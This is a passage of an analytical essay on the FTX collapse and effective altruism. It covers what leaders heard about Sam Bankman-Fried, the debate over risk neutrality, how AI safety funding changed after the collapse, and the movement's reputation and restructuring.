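There is good evidence for the damaging facts, though West's experience was different on some points. One person told TIME that Bankman-Fried had said, "I could destroy you." West, by contrast, told job candidates not to join Alameda, with Bankman-Fried's knowledge, and his severance agreement left him free to criticise the firm. Alameda even paid him in cash for shares he had only discussed informally. This suggests that Bankman-Fried could treat a departing employee fairly, but it does little to rebut the complaint about misreported numbers, and West agreed that the accounting was bad. He also thought Bankman-Fried was a bad chief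 executive, and recalled that the firm made less in his time there than it would have by buying and holding bitcoin.

It is harder to say whether these facts predicted serious harm. West thinks he could have foreseen that a firm with poor accounts would grow without fixing them, but the scale of the problem at FTX still baffled him. None of the people who complained in 2018 told TIME that they had foreseen a fraud like this one. They had predicted that Alameda would collapse, but it and FTX then appeared to make billions. According to MacAskill, several of them concluded that they had misjudged Bankman-Fried or that he had matured. Some traded on FTX, and others advised the Future Fund or took its grants.

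Profits were a poor reason to drop the complaints about honesty, because they are evidence that a founder can make money but only weak evidence that he tells investors the truth. A commenter on MacAskill's post wrote that people who stayed on good terms with FTX kept their access to its money, which makes their silence in 2022 less reassuring.

A few people remained worried. Another commenter had estimated in November 2021 that FTX customers faced a 10 per cent chance per year of losing their funds, and cut this to 5 per cent in March 2022. He was thinking of hacks and bad investments rather than fraud, and he lost some of his own savings in the bankruptcy. Forecasters on Metaculus put the risk of a default in 2022 at 1.3 per cent. So it would be unfair to say that anyone should have foreseen the fraud, but a 5 per cent chance a year that the movement's largest new donor would lose his customers'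 money was surely enough to justify asking hard questions.

Accounts conflict over what leaders heard. TIME's sources say at least three people warned MacAskill in 2018 and 2019, and that Mac Aulay specifically raised Bankman-Fried's honesty. Semafor's *Effective altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* (2022) had already reported that the Centre for Effective Altruism's trustees considered allegations of unethical business practices in 2018 and took no action. MacAskill remembers complaints about competence and risk, with people describing Bankman-Fried as reckless, uninterested in management and inclined to double down instead of accepting a lower return. However, TIME saw emails from the period in which a senior figure in the movement wrote of raising Bankman-Fried's trustworthiness with MacAskill, who dismissed the worry as "rumor". An email from the time is better evidence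 than a memory from six years later, so MacAskill probably did hear about dishonesty and gave it little weight.

A more serious allegation has weaker support. Naia Bouscal, a former Alameda engineer, told TIME that MacAskill had "basically threatened" Mac Aulay in a phone call. Bouscal was with Mac Aulay during the call but was not on it. MacAskill told Clearer Thinking that he had since contacted the person concerned, who agreed that the conversation was heated but did not think he had meant to intimidate her. MacAskill also remembered the conversation as being about something else.

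Effective altruism's leaders controlled how much the movement depended on Bankman-Fried and how warmly they spoke of him, but they could hardly have stopped FTX, which raised money from some of the world's best-known investors without their help. Bankman-Fried stayed on the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism's US arm until 2019. MacAskill says he asked the investor closest to the dispute whether to remove Bankman-Fried, and the investor saw no need. The Centre later promised a policy on checking donors, after US prosecutors indicted Ben Delo, another of its crypto donors. It also hired a firm to research anyone giving more than $20,000 a year. It has not said publicly what such checks found about FTX.

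The argument therefore better supports a narrower conclusion than the one TIME implied. The movement's leaders bear little responsibility for customers' losses, but considerable responsibility for leaving grantees and the movement's reputation so exposed to one man.

West thought that relying only on people to get better at noticing warning signs was fragile. He also wanted checks that run by default and depend less on someone becoming suspicious. Findings from the UK charity regulator, the Charity Commission, give him some support. Its *Charity Inquiry* (2024) examined Effective Ventures' British charity, where one trustee ran the FTX Foundation and another advised the Future Fund. It found that people could not always tell whether the two were acting for the charity or for the foundation. Until October 2022, a month before the collapse, trustees did not have to disclose possible conflicts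 of interest when they joined the board. The charity had financial policies but did not follow them consistently, and it had no dedicated finance team until 2022.

The Commission found no evidence of unmanaged conflicts of interest over FTX money or of any trustee acting against the charity's interests. After the collapse, the trustees without FTX ties quickly set aside the £3.3 million and $300,000 that the charity still held from FTX and its affiliates. The inquiry did not examine what anyone had heard about Alameda in 2018, so it does not clear the leaders on that point.

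### How 80,000 Hours presented him

For years 80,000 Hours had used Bankman-Fried as a model of earning to give. Its head of research, Rob Wiblin, interviewed him for its podcast in February 2022, and 80,000 Hours (2022) released the episode in April. Wiblin introduced him as a vegan who slept on a beanbag at the office and lived with roommates, and gave out the Future Fund's web address twice. Wiblin raised doubts about whether Bankman-Fried would give his fortune away, but partly answered them himself by telling Bankman-Fried that fast cars and yachts would do nothing for him. Bankman-Fried admitted that he liked "nice apartments", and at the time he was living in a $30 million penthouse, though he shared it with nine other people.

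The episode's written summary went further. It offered a choice between a certain $1 billion to donate and a 10 per cent chance of $15 billion, told readers to take the gamble, and called this approach "totally rational". Later that year, in *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving*, Wiblin (2022) called the phrase something between an oversimplification and an error. He said he had never believed that donors should be indifferent to risk with sums that large, and that colleagues rarely checked these summaries. The lack of checking explains how the mistake got through, but it is an odd practice for an organisation that gives advice.

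After FTX filed for bankruptcy, 80,000 Hours' *Regarding the collapse of FTX* (2022) withdrew its endorsement of Bankman-Fried and said the organisation felt "shaken". The following May, 80,000 Hours (2023) said it had changed its advice to use him as a negative example, toned down talk of maximising, and begun to vet its case studies more. The last change comes close to conceding the criticism that it had endorsed him without checking.

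### MacAskill's part

MacAskill introduced Bankman-Fried to effective altruism. By MacAskill's account, they met for lunch in 2012, before he gave a talk on careers, when Bankman-Fried was an MIT student active on a forum about utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most total wellbeing. Six months later Bankman-Fried had an internship at Jane Street. They were not in touch in 2020, but MacAskill contacted him in early 2021, once the scale of Bankman-Fried's wealth was public, to find out whether he still meant to give it away. In January 2022 MacAskill began advising Bankman-Fried's new foundation, part-time and unpaid. He argued for keeping FTX's name off the Future Fund because he thought tying a foundation to a crypto company was a bad idea.

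MacAskill was less cautious in what he said about Bankman-Fried himself. On a podcast in 2022 he described himself as "remarkably aligned with Sam". When Elon Musk was buying Twitter that year, MacAskill texted him, offering to introduce Bankman-Fried as a possible partner. Musk asked whether he vouched for him, and MacAskill replied, "Very much so!" MacAskill has since explained that Bankman-Fried thought Twitter would be a good investment, and that he himself only wanted to let the two men talk. This would be a fair defence of an introduction, but MacAskill had also vouched for Bankman-Fried.

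MacAskill's first response to the collapse was angry. In *A personal statement on FTX* (2022), he wrote that he had trusted Bankman-Fried and that, if the reports of misused deposits were true, those responsible had "entirely abandoned" the movement's principles. Readers asked what checks he had made before joining the Future Fund and whether he had known about the split at Alameda. He did not answer publicly for well over a year. He says his own lawyers advised him not to speak, and that Mintz later objected because his comments might influence other witnesses.

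When he did answer, in April 2024, he said he had been too quick to assume that people who shared his ideals were honest. He had also asked a crypto investor from outside the movement about Bankman-Fried, and the investor had told him, "He is a god." But he mainly stressed governance. FTX had no functioning board, risk department or chief financial officer, and he thought that knowing this would have helped much more than better gossip about its founder's character. He is probably right, but this counts against him, because even though spotting a fraud from outside is very hard, anyone advising on how to give away a company's billions could have asked who its chief financial officer was.

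### Risk neutrality

Critics who blame the movement's ideas focus on risk neutrality, which means ranking gambles only by their average payoff, however likely ruin is. Bankman-Fried defended it in a January 2022 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (Conversations with Tyler, 2022). Cowen described a game with a 51 per cent chance of doubling the Earth and a 49 per cent chance of destroying it, and asked whether he would keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried accepted, on condition that the second Earth added as much value as the first.

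Each round multiplies the average outcome by 0.51 × 2, or 1.02. The chance of avoiding ruin is multiplied by only 0.51.

| Rounds | Chance of avoiding ruin | Winnings if not ruined | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 × stake | 1.02 × stake |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 × stake | 1.10 × stake |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 × stake | 1.22 × stake |
| 20 | 0.00014% | about 1 million × stake | 1.49 × stake |

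After ten rounds the average is up by 22 per cent, but the Earth has only about a 1 in 840 chance of surviving. A risk-neutral player never has a reason to stop, since one more round always raises the average. Cowen suggested that continuing to play leads to near-certain extinction. Bankman-Fried replied that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

Few people accept this, but the usual objection to risk neutrality about money does not apply to Cowen's game, because the prize is defined as twice the value. The objection is that a donor funds the best projects first, so later dollars do less good. A 10 per cent chance of $15 billion is better than a certain $1 billion only if $15 billion does at least ten times as much good as $1 billion. The average dollar of the larger sum must therefore do at least two-thirds as much good as the average dollar of the smaller one. Wiblin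 guessed that in the small fields Bankman-Fried cared about, the last grant would probably do less than half as much good per dollar as the first, and he leaned towards the safe billion. His guess doesn't quite settle the choice, because if the value of a dollar falls in a straight line, the safe option is better only if the last dollar does less than about a third as much good as the first. Misha Yagudin replied with a similar estimate but thought the gamble was still worth taking.

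Two of Wiblin's other points seem stronger. When a large foundation loses everything, it leaves behind people who have built careers and organisations around its support, and this is worse than if the foundation had never existed. Donors also tend to lose money in the same downturns, so others may be unable to fill the gap.

Bankman-Fried was gambling with customers' deposits, and none of this would matter much if the money had been his own. Most people think good intentions cannot override the duty not to steal. Utilitarians need not believe in such duties, but a bet that sends its winnings to charity and its losses to depositors can look attractive even to them only if they ignore the depositors' losses. MacAskill has long argued that utilitarians should keep to strong rules against lying and stealing, because people who calculate exceptions for themselves tend to get them wrong.

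The movement had published plenty of warnings of that kind, and MacAskill's 2022 statement pointed to several, including passages in his own latest book. But the movement also told ambitious young people to think bigger and take more risks. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin said that altruists should "kind of want to just be risk neutral", and Bankman-Fried agreed. His parents had already raised him to judge acts by their consequences, and he was debating utilitarianism online before he met MacAskill. The movement gave him more reasons to do what he was inclined to do anyway, and praised him when it seemed to work.

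### What drove him

At the trial, Ellison testified that Bankman-Fried called himself a utilitarian and thought that rules against lying and stealing did not fit into that view. She recalled him believing that the only rule that mattered was to do whatever produced the most good. She also said he would happily flip a coin that might destroy the world if the other side made it more than twice as good. Ellison was hoping for a lighter sentence, but her account of the coin flip almost exactly matched what he had told Cowen in public.

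At sentencing, Judge Kaplan treated the coin flip as central to understanding Bankman-Fried's conduct, but he did not consider him a misguided altruist. He thought Bankman-Fried wanted political power, knew he was committing crimes, and regretted only that he had made a bad bet on whether he would get caught.

Bankman-Fried's messages to Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, appeared a few days after the bankruptcy. Piper had reminded him of an earlier interview in which he said that people should not do unethical things for the greater good, and he told her that this wasn't really true. When she then asked whether "the ethics stuff" was "mostly a front", he more or less said yes. The most natural reading is that his professed respect for ordinary moral rules was a front. Many readers instead took his answer as a confession that his altruism was fake, which the context makes doubtful. He later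 said he had meant the gestures companies make to look good, and that his concern for causes such as global health was real. This fits some of the messages but not that exchange, and by then he had good reason to soften what he had said. If the most natural reading is right, the messages support Ellison's testimony.

*Going Infinite* also presents Bankman-Fried as sincere, though very strange. It quotes private writing in which he says he feels no pleasure, love or pride. It also quotes Constance Wang, a senior FTX colleague, who decided after the collapse that he had "absolutely zero empathy". Critics accused Lewis of being charmed by his subject. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in a long review that the book's own stories show that Bankman-Fried lied habitually and that Lewis failed to notice. MacAskill has taken some comfort from Lewis seeing no sign of fraud despite all his access,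 but this offers little reassurance if the critics are right about Lewis.

MacAskill doubts that Bankman-Fried calculated that fraud would do the most good. He cites research by Eugene Soltes, a Harvard Business School professor, who found that executives who commit fraud rarely weigh up the decision and often do not think of it as fraud. MacAskill has an obvious interest in an explanation that leaves out philosophy, but no such calculation came to light at the trial. His other argument, that the fraud was plainly a terrible bet by utilitarian standards, is less convincing, because Bankman-Fried was so sure of his own judgment that he could easily have got the odds wrong.

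The accounts of Bankman-Fried as a sincere utilitarian and as a man who wanted power are largely compatible, because someone convinced that he will use money and influence better than anyone else has a reason to want as much of both as he can get. In June 2022, when lenders were recalling their loans, he could have let Alameda fail and at least tried to protect FTX's customers from losses. If Ellison told the truth, he used their deposits to keep Alameda running, which broadly fits how the people who left Alameda in 2018 had described him.

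## AI safety funding and effective altruism's standing after the collapse

When FTX failed, its grantees lost money they had already budgeted, and AI safety groups also lost the much larger sums they had expected in later years. By 2025 other donors had more than replaced this funding, but most of the new money again came from one funder. The collapse also somewhat damaged effective altruism's reputation, mostly among people who knew the movement well, and its reputation recovered more slowly than the funding.

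### How much money went missing

AI safety's immediate loss was fairly small, at most the roughly $30 million that the Future Fund had earmarked for it, part of which the fund had already paid. Any estimate of the fund's later giving is guesswork. If it had given away $100 million to $1 billion a year, with AI still receiving 15 per cent, the field might have received $15 million to $150 million a year. Much of that money never existed, because Bankman-Fried's fortune depended heavily on FTT and similar tokens.

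Two compilations give rough totals for AI safety funding. Stephen McAleese's *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, written in 2023 and updated in January 2025, adds up grants from funders' public records. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 guide for people seeking grants, relies more on best guesses. Besides Open Philanthropy, the main funders after the collapse were the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly spends Jaan Tallinn's money, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants.

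| Year | AI safety funding | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $9 million | All spending, as the Centre for Effective Altruism estimated it |
| 2022 | $32 million | The Future Fund alone, February to August |
| 2023 | $80 million | Open Philanthropy and the two smaller funds |
| 2024 | $81 million | The same three funders |
| 2024 | $111 million | Those three plus other grant programmes |
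| 2025 | about $550 million | Sum of the bulletin's estimates |
| 2026 | about $1.8 billion | Sum of the bulletin's forecasts |

McAleese counted only work on risks from advanced AI, leaving out subjects such as privacy and fairness. The totals also omit university research and the safety teams inside AI companies. McAleese estimated spending on the teams at four companies at about $32 million a year by multiplying the number of staff by a typical salary and doubling the result to cover other costs.

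The jump between 2024 and 2025 partly reflects a change in counting. Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in 2025, accounts for $64 million of the 2024 total and $400 million of the 2025 total. But Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says its giving to all causes rose by over 50 per cent, to more than $1 billion. That is an increase of roughly $350 million, and nearly all of it would have had to go to AI to match those figures. Funding did grow, but probably by much less than fivefold.

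The evidence suggests that funding plateaued in the two years after the collapse. A reader calculated from Jacco Rubens' *Historical EA funding data* (2025) that longtermist grants were 13 per cent lower in 2024 than in 2022. Rubens first concluded that effective altruist grantmaking as a whole was steadily declining, but withdrew this after readers pointed out donors missing from the data. The AI safety field did not shrink either. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) put its full-time workforce in 2022 at about 400, of whom 100 did non-technical work such as policy. By 2025, 489 people were doing non-technical work alone.

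### The first months

Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, but it now had to consider many projects that FTX would have funded. Within days it paused most new longtermist grants, expecting the pause to last about a month. It honoured existing commitments and kept making some urgent grants, especially small ones. It also said it would raise its bar for funding, because more projects were now competing for the same money. The bar was informal guidance that staff used to decide which requests to fund generously, examine closely or reject.

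The bar for funding would probably have risen somewhat even if FTX had survived. Technology shares had fallen through 2022, including those of Meta, the source of much of the fortune behind Open Philanthropy, and Open Philanthropy's own spending had been rising.

Open Philanthropy did not offer a general rescue to FTX's grantees. They could apply if their work fell within its areas, and it would judge them alongside everyone else. Some effective altruists thought it should spend more than usual for a year, because a sudden shortage leaves unusually good projects without money. One suggested asking the Future Fund's former staff which of their grants they rated highest. Others replied that some projects had been getting money only because FTX had so much of it, and that three-month grants to help people wind down would be a better use of funds. Both arguments seem right about some projects,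 but telling the projects apart took time, and people who had just lost their salaries could not wait long.

The Long-Term Future Fund was the natural place to turn for many of the individuals and tiny projects that FTX had funded, because its median AI safety grant was $25,000, about a tenth of Open Philanthropy's. But the fund had received about 40 per cent of its 2022 money from Open Philanthropy and half from direct donations, and those donations were falling. It raised only about $1.3 million in the first eight months of 2023 and granted $6.7 million over the whole year. The field was also exposed to changes in one man's giving through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave about $30 million to AI safety in 2023 but only $13 million in 2024.

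Established groups could do much better. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, received about $2 million from Open Philanthropy in June 2022 and $6.9 million in April 2023, five months after the pause began, according to its *Our funding*. This suggests that the squeeze fell mainly on newer and smaller projects, though one organisation's experience can't prove it.

FTX's effect is also hard to measure because OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 19 days after the bankruptcy filing, so any before-and-after comparison of the field reflects both events. *A genealogy of AI safety* credits ChatGPT with a surge in funding for AI governance, from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. Those two figures don't show how much of the increase came in the final year, but the attention ChatGPT drew surely helped.

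Governments also began funding AI safety. In April 2023 the UK announced £100 million for a taskforce that later became its AI Security Institute, more than the three main private funders gave to AI safety that year. The US National Science Foundation announced $20 million for 2023 and 2024, of which Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million. Only universities and other nonprofits could apply for the US money, so it did little for independent researchers who had lost FTX grants.

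### The donors of 2026

The bulletin's estimates for the largest private funders, for AI safety only, are as follows.

| Funder | 2025, $ million | Expected in 2026, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| All others | about 25 | about 60 |

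Some of this money appears twice because funders give to one another. The largest forecast, $1 billion from Coefficient for AI, may also be too high. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* puts Coefficient on track to give away $2 billion in 2026 across all its causes. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) announced that Coefficient had committed $1 billion to GiveWell, which mainly funds global health. Unless that commitment covers several years, $1 billion for AI would leave nothing for Coefficient's other causes.

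On these figures, Coefficient's share of the total falls from about 73 per cent in 2025 to 56 per cent in 2026. That looks like progress towards less concentrated funding, and Coefficient now also directs more money from donors other than its founders, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Individual organisations can still depend heavily on it. In October 2026, Epoch AI received $22.7 million from Coefficient and $451,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

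More money is likely to come from Anthropic's founders and staff. The seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. In January, Fortune (2026), citing Forbes, put that wealth at about $3.7 billion each, which makes the pledge worth some $21 billion. The company's valuation has since risen a great deal. In February Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. Semafor expects the two main channels for the new AI fortunes to be Coefficient, which Anthropic's executives favour, and the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI.

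AI safety funding has remained dependent on a few donors and is becoming dependent on company share prices again. If Anthropic's shares halved, so would the value of its founders' pledge. The comparison with FTX is limited, because Anthropic's valuation comes from outside investors buying into the company, whereas much of Bankman-Fried's wealth was in his own company's tokens. A fall in the share price would also shrink future grants without giving anyone a right to reclaim old ones. But a charity that hires staff on the strength of a pledge risks, as FTX's grantees did, that the money will not arrive.

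Anthropic's money also raises a problem that FTX's did not, at least not on this scale, because the donors own part of a company that the field is supposed to scrutinise. Some effective altruists fear that the money will pull AI safety towards technical research and away from regulation or campaigns against AI companies. This could happen without anyone acting in bad faith, since people who joined an AI company because they thought technical work was the best way to reduce the danger will naturally want to fund more of it.

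### Members and strangers

In December 2022 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to the movement, surveyed 1,312 effective altruists about the crisis. Their average satisfaction with the community was 0.54 points lower on a 10-point scale than they remembered it being at the start of November. Thirty-one per cent said they had substantially lost trust in the movement's public figures or leaders, not counting staff of FTX and Alameda, and 38 per cent agreed that they were less likely to associate themselves with effective altruism publicly. More respondents said the crisis had given them concerns about the movement's central organisations (58 per cent) than about its principles (25 per cent).

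West (2023), then interim head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, concluded in *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* from this and other surveys that FTX had not changed sentiment much overall. Several readers objected that half a point is a lot on this sort of scale, since people who would rate a community 3 out of 10 have usually left it. Their argument is stronger, because 43 per cent of the 951 people who gave both ratings lowered theirs and only 4 per cent raised them.

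Satisfaction ratings recorded at the time fell after the collapse, though people may remember a larger drop. *EA Survey 2022* reports an average of 7.26 in 2020 and 6.95 among people who answered after the collapse. A smaller survey of 398 members a year later found an average of 6.77. By then, 31 per cent had stopped using the name "EA" while still promoting its ideas. FTX was no longer the main complaint. Among those who explained their dissatisfaction, more people named the movement's choice of causes or its leadership than FTX as a very important reason.

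Most of the public knew too little about effective altruism for the FTX collapse to change their opinion of it. Between February and April 2025, Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 US adults, and 12 per cent claimed to have heard of effective altruism. But 8 per cent also claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up. After asking people to explain effective altruism, the researchers estimated that only 1 to 2 per cent knew what it was. About 20 per cent had heard of Bankman-Fried, so most of the people who knew of him did not know what effective altruism was.

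Members, by contrast, knew the leaders by name, had often chosen careers on their advice, and had relied on them to judge whose money to take. More engaged members were more worried than others about the leaders and central organisations, but less worried about the principles. One reader of West's round-up said they had lost some trust because of the leaders' silence after the collapse and the lack of visible changes.

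Among Americans who knew of effective altruism, 65 to 70 per cent viewed it positively in 2025 and 20 to 28 per cent negatively. Those who had also heard of FTX rated effective altruism lower. But only 1 to 2 per cent of the sample knew of effective altruism, around 50 to 110 people, which is too few to detect anything but a large change from year to year. *Pulse 2024*, the previous round, found that 51 per cent of those who passed the stricter test of knowledge viewed effective altruism positively and 38 per cent negatively, but the researchers could not reliably distinguish the two years' results.

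A survey of students that ran from November 2022 to February 2023 had similar results. Of the 233 students who had come across effective altruism, 18 mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried. The questions were about what the term meant and where students had first heard it, so they would have missed many who thought less of the movement. Nobody seems to have surveyed the groups whose opinion probably matters most to AI safety, such as machine learning researchers and people in the Bay Area technology industry.

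### What people did

Behaviour changed more than the public surveys would suggest. The rate of new pledges at Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge at least 10 per cent of their income to charity, fell by about 70 per cent in 2023. The movement's newsletter went from gaining about 290 subscribers a month to losing about 150. EA Funds, the donation platform that includes the Long-Term Future Fund, had 20 per cent fewer donors in September 2023 than a year before. Its donor numbers rose by 6 per cent between November and December 2022, compared with an average of 36 per cent between the same months in the previous five years. Visits to the movement's introductory web page fell to their lowest since records began in 2017.

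These figures don't isolate the effect of FTX's collapse. Bitcoin had already lost about two-thirds of its value, and publicity for a book by MacAskill had increased web traffic in summer 2022. Visits to the introductory page may have been falling since February 2022. Giving What We Can also skipped its usual new-year pledge drive in 2023, and organisations that expected hostile coverage probably did less to attract newcomers. Still, donor numbers departed from their earlier pattern the month after the bankruptcy, and falling crypto prices can't easily explain why people unsubscribed from a newsletter. The figures for 80,000 Hours were an exception and showed little sign of damage.

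The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Building sustainable momentum*, a report from early 2026, says that engagement with its programmes fell moderately in 2023 and 2024, then grew by 20 to 25 per cent in 2025. Its London conference that year drew 1,596 people, its largest ever. The Centre chose the measures and had spent the year trying to raise them, so the growth is better evidence that people were still willing to take part than that the movement's reputation had recovered. The report also says that the Centre's work on the movement's image had not yet produced results outside the community, and that the perceived damage made some applicants nervous about joining its communications team.

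### Breaking up Effective Ventures

In November 2023, a year after the collapse, the trustees of Effective Ventures' UK arm decided to break up the organisation by making every project independent. The group's two charities expected this to take one or two years. They reasoned that sharing a legal entity made projects easy to start but meant that a problem with one donor could threaten all of them.

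Giving What We Can left Effective Ventures in August 2024. The Centre for the Governance of AI followed in November, and 80,000 Hours and the research group Forethought left in early 2025, according to Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2025). The last remaining project was the Centre for Effective Altruism, which had by then merged with EA Funds. In early 2026 it still hoped to leave by the middle of the year. The trustees expect to wind down the UK charity after it leaves.

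These organisations are legally independent but still closely connected. The boards that 80,000 Hours announced after its departure included people from Open Philanthropy, the Centre for Effective Altruism, Effective Ventures and Longview. Open Philanthropy also helped pay for the break-up. Its *Centre for Effective Altruism spinout costs* (2024) records a $460,000 grant to the UK charity and a parallel grant to the American one. A lawsuit against one project should no longer endanger the others, but they could still be at risk if Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, changed its mind about funding them.

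Governance inside Effective Ventures became stricter. After the collapse, it kept trustees with real or apparent conflicts of interest out of decisions about FTX and expanded its finance and legal teams, according to Effective Ventures (2024). Board meetings now open with a request to declare conflicts. By June 2025 the UK board had three trustees, and neither MacAskill nor Beckstead was among them. The charities also say they check donors more rigorously, and the UK one immediately sells any cryptocurrency it receives. This protects it if the price falls, but would not have stopped the FTX estate from asking for its money back.

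These reforms did not satisfy people who wanted a public account of what the leaders had known about Bankman-Fried. Readers of West's round-up asked whether anyone had done all the appropriate investigations and published the results. Effective Ventures later declined to publish the Mintz findings, citing confidentiality and legal privilege. Zach Robinson, who wrote its announcement and went on to run the Centre for Effective Altruism, promised to share lessons that were not legally sensitive but gave no date.

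The legal worry justified caution while the estate was still pursuing charities, but it is weaker now that Effective Ventures has settled and the regulator has closed its inquiry. Confidentiality remains a fair objection to publishing witnesses' words, but not to summarising what the warnings said, who received them and how those people responded. Winding up Effective Ventures will make such a summary less likely, because it commissioned the investigation and will no longer exist to publish one.
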